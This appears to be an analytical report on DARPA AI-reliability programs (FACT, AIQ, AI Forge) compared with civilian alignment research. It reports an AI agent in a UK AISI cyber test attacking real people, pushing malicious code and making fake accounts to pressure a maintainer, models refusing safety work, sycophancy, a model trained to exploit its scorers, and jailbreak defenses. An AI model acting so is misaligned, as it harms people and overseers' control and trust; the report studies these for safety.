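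Training the classifier alongside the model improved the record even before any correction. On Snips, an easier dataset of single requests, the full method raised Llama's score only from 92.4 to 93.7 percent. Its 70.5 percent on MultiWOZ was the best result in Dey and colleagues' comparison, but they left out systems trained on additional synthetic data, which generally reach about 80 percent. The method also needs a fixed list of slots and labelled training data, so it would not transfer directly to an open-ended conversation, such as one about a military plan.

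The experiments also indicate roughly how much friction would be needed. When the system filled in every missing slot with a probability of at least 0.5, it intervened on 7.5 percent of turns and Llama's score rose to 69.3 percent. With a threshold of 0.4, it intervened on 8.9 percent of turns, but the score was slightly lower, at 69.0 percent, because the system added more slots that the user had never mentioned. If it asked the user instead of filling in the slots, questions about omissions alone would interrupt about one turn in thirteen at the 0.5 threshold. That seems tolerable for booking a hotel, but perhaps not in an emergency.

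### Simulated users and real ones

In both papers, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, simulated the user in the interactive tests. Dey and colleagues instructed it to confirm or reject each detail based on the conversation. They argue that a real cooperative user would probably do better, and treat their result as a lower limit.

That argument applies to users who pay attention, but FACT was meant for users who don't. Someone who habitually accepts an AI system's suggestions may also click "agree" when it asks for confirmation. Neither test measured whether friction makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer, so the papers show that it can improve a system's performance, but not whether it reduces over-reliance. İnan and colleagues acknowledge that too many questions could frustrate users and drive them away, and suggest adjusting the amount of friction to the person.

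Another FACT team, led by Jonathan May of the University of Southern California, worked with real people. The University of Maryland lists a study of about a dozen games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in which an AI system advised novices and experienced players. Some of the advice helped novices compete with the experienced players. Having advice available could help even players who did not follow it, which suggests that it prompted them to think.

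The same list includes a more direct experiment on over-reliance, published in 2024, although the work may have begun before the FACT award. Participants checked factual claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. They were much faster with the explanations than with search results, and about as accurate overall. But when the model was wrong, participants trusted it too much and did worse than the baseline. Showing them arguments for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but worked no better than showing them the retrieved evidence. A system designed to introduce friction should therefore have to outperform a plain list of sources, which is harder to beat than a chatbot that never asks questions.

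### AIQ: from test scores to predictions

AIQ, the full program that DARPA solicited in June 2024, addresses the broader problem of predicting what a generative AI system can do. DARPA objected that current evaluation amounts to giving AI systems quizzes, even though a model that answers a question correctly might fail on a simple rewording of it.

In the solicitation, DARPA also blamed poor scoring for the impression that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80 to 95 percent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11 to 60 percent, so a test that gives credit only for complete answers makes gradual progress look sudden.

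DARPA wanted researchers to predict capabilities at three levels:

- **Specific problems.** Use a model's results on some questions to predict its performance on similar ones.
- **Classes of problems.** Predict performance across a whole type of task, such as logical reasoning, and on tasks that combine several types.
- **Natural classes.** Start from the type of task and work out which model design suits it best, ideally before training. For example, would Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, be better at logical reasoning?

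Theory teams derive mathematical results, and evaluation teams test them on large models. DARPA did not allow an organization to do both. The program has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and model designs.

For specific problems, the target is to predict test values to within 5 percent. Evaluators might hide some of a model's test results, have a theory team predict them from the rest, and compare the two. This measures the predictions' accuracy, but hitting the target repeatedly would not amount to a guarantee, which also needs a proof whose assumptions hold in practice.

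The known contracts are larger than AIE awards, though by less than one might expect of a full program. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award of $1,768,725 to SRI International on 15 May 2025. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead test and evaluation. If work began around the date of SRI's award, the first phase would have ended in about November 2026.

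### Results so far

Some AIQ teams have published theoretical work. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), which acknowledges AIQ funding, is about a simplified task in which a model infers a numerical relationship from examples in its prompt. It relates performance on this task to the model's depth and width, the amount of context and the training time. The task is simple enough to allow exact mathematics, but the results may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), also with AIQ funding, is closer to the program's first level because it is about predicting benchmark results from incomplete sets of stored answers.

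Kitware's main contribution is a toolkit called MAGNET, which is built around evaluation cards. Each card records a theoretical claim, its assumptions and the experiment that would test it. The claim might be that, under certain conditions, a model will answer between 75 and 85 percent of arithmetic questions correctly. The toolkit would then run the experiment and report whether the claim held. *MAGNET*, a workshop paper from late 2025, describes the toolkit as a prototype and presents a plan rather than findings.

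Patrick Shafto, the program manager, reviewed the first year in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he conceded that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the keynote covered recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Kitware gives no figure for how close any team has come to the 5 percent target.

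Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a particular model and its users satisfy those assumptions. MAGNET is meant to help check whether they do. Kitware plans to use it to generate difficult problems outside the usual range of the test data. A failure on such problems could refute a claim, but a pass would support it only for the kinds of problem tested.

### What a performance guarantee assumes

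Even without a new theory, an evaluator can already guarantee something about a model's average accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of test items needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, both are 0.05, so *n* must be at least 738. If a model gets 90 percent of 738 items right, its true average accuracy is between 85 and 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The formula works for any model and any number of possible tasks, but reducing the error to 1 point at the same confidence requires 18,445 items.

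A bound of this type depends only on the test score and the number of items. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) illustrates the limitation with adaptors, small add-ons that fit a language model to a task. Two adaptors with the same score on the same test get the same bound, even if one takes a thousand times as many bits to describe. PAC-Bayes bounds, which come from statistical learning theory, also account for this complexity and give tighter guarantees for the more compact adaptors. AIQ's theory teams are looking for other information of this sort that would let them predict more than a test score can.

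Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the test items are independent. If an evaluator writes 50 problems and rewords each about 15 times, the test has roughly 750 items but provides much less information than 750 separate problems would. *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (2025) relies on a similar condition to bound the error of an evaluation method from a limited sample.

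The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that tasks in use come from the same distribution as tasks in the test. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of routine questions right and 60 percent of unusual ones. On a test with nine routine questions for every unusual one, its expected accuracy is 91.5 percent. If half the questions in a crisis were unusual, its expected accuracy would fall to 77.5 percent, even though the model had not changed and the guarantee was correct for the original mix of questions.

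More sophisticated bounds often share this restriction. The guarantee in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) holds for datasets drawn from the same distribution as the observed sample. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) extends a guarantee to somewhat different data if someone can put an upper limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one, but the audit does not estimate that distance. In the crisis example, the two mixes of questions differ by 40 percentage points, so a general bound could guarantee only that accuracy would stay above 51.5 percent, which is of little use to a commander.

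*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the most important kind of generalization for generative AI is to problems unlike anything the system encountered during development. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee for such problems unless the test items are a random sample of them. It also gives no guarantee against an attacker, who can search for inputs on which the model fails.

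Finally, an average can conceal rare but severe failures. If a model makes a disastrous mistake on one task in 1,000, a test of 738 items has a 48 percent chance of finding no such mistakes. If it finds none, an evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 4 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the model would have to complete about 300,000 independent test items without a disastrous mistake.

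## AI Forge and the comparison with civilian AI safety research

### Whether the six projects fit together

Five of the six projects dealt with failures from four sources: attackers (QED for RML and RED), noisy measurements (Enabling Confidence), users' misplaced trust (FACT) and tests that predict performance poorly (AIQ). The sixth, UGB, studied people.

Accurate error estimates like those that Enabling Confidence sought could in principle help a FACT system decide when to interrupt the user. But the project's results would be hard to apply directly, because Enabling Confidence dealt with errors in quantities such as a target's distance and speed, while a booking assistant needs the probability that it has misunderstood a request.

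The six projects were probably separate efforts prompted by the same general worry, though there is some evidence of a common plan. QED for RML and RED both fit the adversarial AI part of the AI Next campaign, and the AI Forward workshops informed FACT. But a shared campaign is a loose connection. No common testbed or formal hand-over between the projects has come to light, and the known contractors do not overlap. Different offices ran Enabling Confidence and AIQ, and their program managers could have chosen similar topics without coordinating.

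### Ensembles and jailbreak defenses

The nearest civilian counterpart to QED for RML is research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested a defense that uses one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. They trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the defense reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent.

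As with an ensemble, a second classifier helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. But in the QED for RML experiments, the attacker could make only tiny changes to an image, and each image had one correct label. A jailbreak can be any text, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. A proof that no alteration below a certain size will succeed has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks.

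Researchers therefore rely more on people trying to break the defense. Anthropic invited the public to attack an online version of its system, and four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge. This test is more realistic than an attack on a set of small photographs, but it shows only what those participants managed in the time they had. The DVERGE experiments under QED for RML included attackers with full access to the models, which is harder to defend against than the limited access the public had.

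### Friction and sycophancy

FACT addressed users who agree too readily with a chatbot, whereas research on sycophancy addresses chatbots that agree too readily with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

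Those ratings support DARPA's suspicion that commercial incentives discourage friction. A company that trains a model on users' approval may teach it to flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update made the model flatter users, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The two problems can also combine. Suppose the officer planning the convoy's route answers the question about weight by insisting that the bridge will hold. A sycophantic model might then drop a correct objection, and the officer would get bad advice even though the question introduced friction. FACT's published methods add questions or corrections to a dialogue, while researchers working on sycophancy often try to change how the model is trained, so a system for high-stakes advice might need both.

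Civilian research has stronger evidence about the effect on people. Cheng and colleagues measured it in real people, whereas the main FACT papers used a language model to simulate the user. But Cheng's experiments concerned personal conflicts, and a soldier checking a route might react differently.

### Performance guarantees and guaranteed safe AI

AIQ also has a civilian relative with a similar name and a more ambitious aim. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of methods with three parts:

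- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body partly inspired by DARPA, set aside £59 million for a program on this idea, Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful but untrusted AI system act only when there was a proof that the action was safe enough. As of December 2026, there is no known demonstration of a complete gatekeeper on a working system.

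For an electricity grid, an AIQ-style result might predict that a model will choose the right setting 95 percent of the time, give or take 5 percentage points. A gatekeeper would allow a setting only if it could prove that the setting would not overload a power line. The AIQ-style result would help an operator decide whether the model is useful, while the gatekeeper would protect the grid even if the model were incompetent or had unintended aims.

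Both depend on assumptions that mathematics alone cannot check. AIQ's predictions can fail if the tasks in use differ from those tested, and a gatekeeper's proof can fail if the world model omits something, such as a fallen tree on a power line. A useful world model is plausible for electricity grids, which engineers understand well, but much harder to imagine for a conversation or a battlefield. AIQ does not protect against the worst case, but it can study general-purpose models as they are. Kitware, its evaluation contractor, lists medicine and manufacturing as well as defense among the possible uses.

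### Models with unintended aims

The main difference between the AIE projects and civilian alignment research is that alignment researchers also study misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended aims. The AIE calls covered AI systems only as targets of deception or sources of error.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests AI models for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in safety-related work.

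In July 2026, the institute got more worrying evidence by accident. It was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network, and some of them acted against real people and organizations instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with one model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

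The rate of nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, because the test conditions were unusual. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what they can do. The institute also told Cyber Daily that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, which left no apparent solution and pushed the models toward more transgressive methods.

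One charitable explanation is that the model honestly mistook the real people for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

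The model pursued the goal that the testers had set but disregarded the limits on how to reach it. This behaviour does not imply that the model wanted to hurt anyone, but UK AISI still counts it as a failure of alignment. UK AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within its limits.

None of the AIE projects would have directly addressed such a failure. Nobody had altered the model's input, and no user was accepting its advice too readily. AIQ might predict how often a model solves this type of task, but a success rate would not show whether the model had used forbidden methods unless the evaluators checked for them.

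### A simulated market for studying deception

DARPA has since taken some interest in deception by AI systems themselves. In September 2026 it invited small businesses to build a simulated market where AI agents trade, so that researchers can measure how the agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. Its reasons included over-reliance and the risk that chatbots give users new biases or encourage delusions. The topic combines concerns from FACT, UGB and AIQ, although its reference list includes none of the papers discussed here from those projects.

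The first phase lasts 12 months. The companies must build the market, supply it with a stream of simulated news and run agents based on at least ten language models. They must also show that the market achieves more than 90 percent allocative efficiency, meaning that its trades produce more than 90 percent of the greatest possible value. For example, if one agent values a radio at $100 and another at $80, selling it to the second achieves 80 percent efficiency.

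In the 24-month second phase, at least one agent stands in for a human user so researchers can study how the AI system under test influences people. Researchers need only the system's answers, not access to its internal workings. They also do not have to define in advance which traits are harmful, because they can compare the agents' decisions with those of people in similar markets.

This is a sensible way to notice unexpected behavior, but it has two weaknesses. The stand-in for the user may not respond as a person would, which was also a limitation of the FACT experiments. An agent may also behave differently if it concludes that the market is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a simulation is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it suspects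 a test.

### What AI Forge adds

AI Forge, which DARPA announced in June 2026, comes much closer to civilian alignment research. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests commercial AI systems. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a presidential order in September told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence".

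The program's first list of problems came from a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 challenges in three areas, or thrusts:

- **AI interpretability.** Researchers would find out which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and explain failures that develop over many steps.
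- **AI control.** Researchers would develop ways to keep increasingly capable AI systems within their operators' intentions.
- **Adversarial robustness.** Researchers would protect models from corrupted training data and from attackers who adapt as they go.

The last of these continues the work of QED for RML and RED with newer systems and attacks. The bigger change is that DARPA now names failures of intent, such as goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people want. The coding model that rewrites its tests would be an example if training had rewarded it only for passing them.

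The other is goal misgeneralization, which DARPA describes as a capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean something narrower, in which the agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. DARPA's description would also cover an agent that lost its skill at avoiding obstacles and fell into a pit.

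That distinction matters because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. DARPA covers the narrower idea elsewhere in the document, where it warns of "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intends.

### Terms and progress

AI Forge resembles AIE in its small, fast awards, but differs in who can apply and who manages the work.

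| | AIE | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Up to $1 million | $750,000 to $3 million or more |
| Length | Up to 18 months | Up to 12 months |
| Who can lead a project | Universities and companies | US universities and military academies |
| Agreement | Other Transaction with DARPA | Subcontract with Riverside Research, the program's administrator |

The range of awards comes from DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. The first round had a lower cap of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. The cap covers salaries and overheads but not cloud computing, which applicants estimate separately. Keeping computing outside the cap could be a substantial benefit, because few universities can afford to experiment on the largest models.

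DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. No award has become public since, so AI Forge can only be assessed on its plans.

DARPA is already changing those plans and intends to revise the challenges every six months. For the second round, GovSignals lists nine challenges instead of 15, along with a fourth thrust, AI assurance. The new thrust's challenges include how to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The latter question is close to the one AIQ has struggled with. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field, but a team could finish a one-year project after DARPA had replaced the challenge it was working on.

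### Whether industry neglects this research

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that the challenges it addresses are "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. Marge, who manages AI Forge, said in a presentation, "The market will not solve this organically". Neither source includes figures for industry spending.

This is doubtful as a general claim about interpretability, since AI companies have their own teams working on it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using interpretability among other methods. This is very similar to the diagnostic work DARPA wants.

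Civilian government bodies also fund alignment research. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project was supporting 60 research projects and that total funding had reached £27 million.

The claim is more convincing for particular problems. The fourth team in the Anthropic experiment could not see the model's internals or training data, and it failed. A military customer may be in the same position with a system it has bought, and one AI Forge challenge is to explain failures without access to the internals. A developer that can inspect its own model has less reason to solve that problem. Companies also have little reason to work on connecting AI to old military equipment or meeting military certification rules.

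There is also a non-military case for public funding. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies and governments need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure, and that this requires more research on evaluating unexpected behavior and preparing for large numbers of AI agents. Many companies would benefit from such research, so no single company has an incentive to pay for all of it.

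### The debate over military funding

Some alignment researchers welcome AI Forge because they want their research to reach government and military systems. Armed forces are adopting AI anyway, and an agent that disregards its limits could do far more harm with access to weapons than as a coding tool. The program would give university researchers access to computing and advanced models. Civilian developers could use the results, since DARPA wants projects to share their work under permissive open-source licenses.

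One objection is that the program could compromise researchers' independence. The companies that make the leading models sit on the program's scientific advisory board and supply computing and model credits, so a team might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about one of them. A council led by DARPA and NSF makes the final choice of projects, which limits the companies' influence, but the teams still depend on the companies' models.

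The staffing rules are another difficulty. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. Open publication would let excluded researchers use the results, but they would have little say in what the projects study.

A deeper objection is about whose intentions the system should follow. DARPA wants evidence that AI performance is "aligned with our national security interests", and a system that reliably obeys its operator would also obey an unlawful or reckless order. Supporters can reply that law and the chain of command are supposed to prevent such orders, and that neither can restrain a machine that ignores its operators. This is a good argument for control as a minimum requirement, but it does little to reassure anyone who doubts that those restraints will work.

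The hardest objection to answer is that successful research could put AI into more weapons sooner. DARPA expects the research to "accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". It holds that the operational benefits of systems that continue learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A researcher who thinks the military should not use these systems at all would, by securing them, help remove an obstacle to their use.

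Unreliability gives commanders a reason to delay deploying AI, although they may deploy some systems anyway, which is the usual argument for making them reliable. Whether better safety research reduces the overall danger depends partly on whether officials will refuse to approve a system when the evidence is bad. AI Forge is meant to give certification officials better evidence, but the military would still decide whether to deploy.
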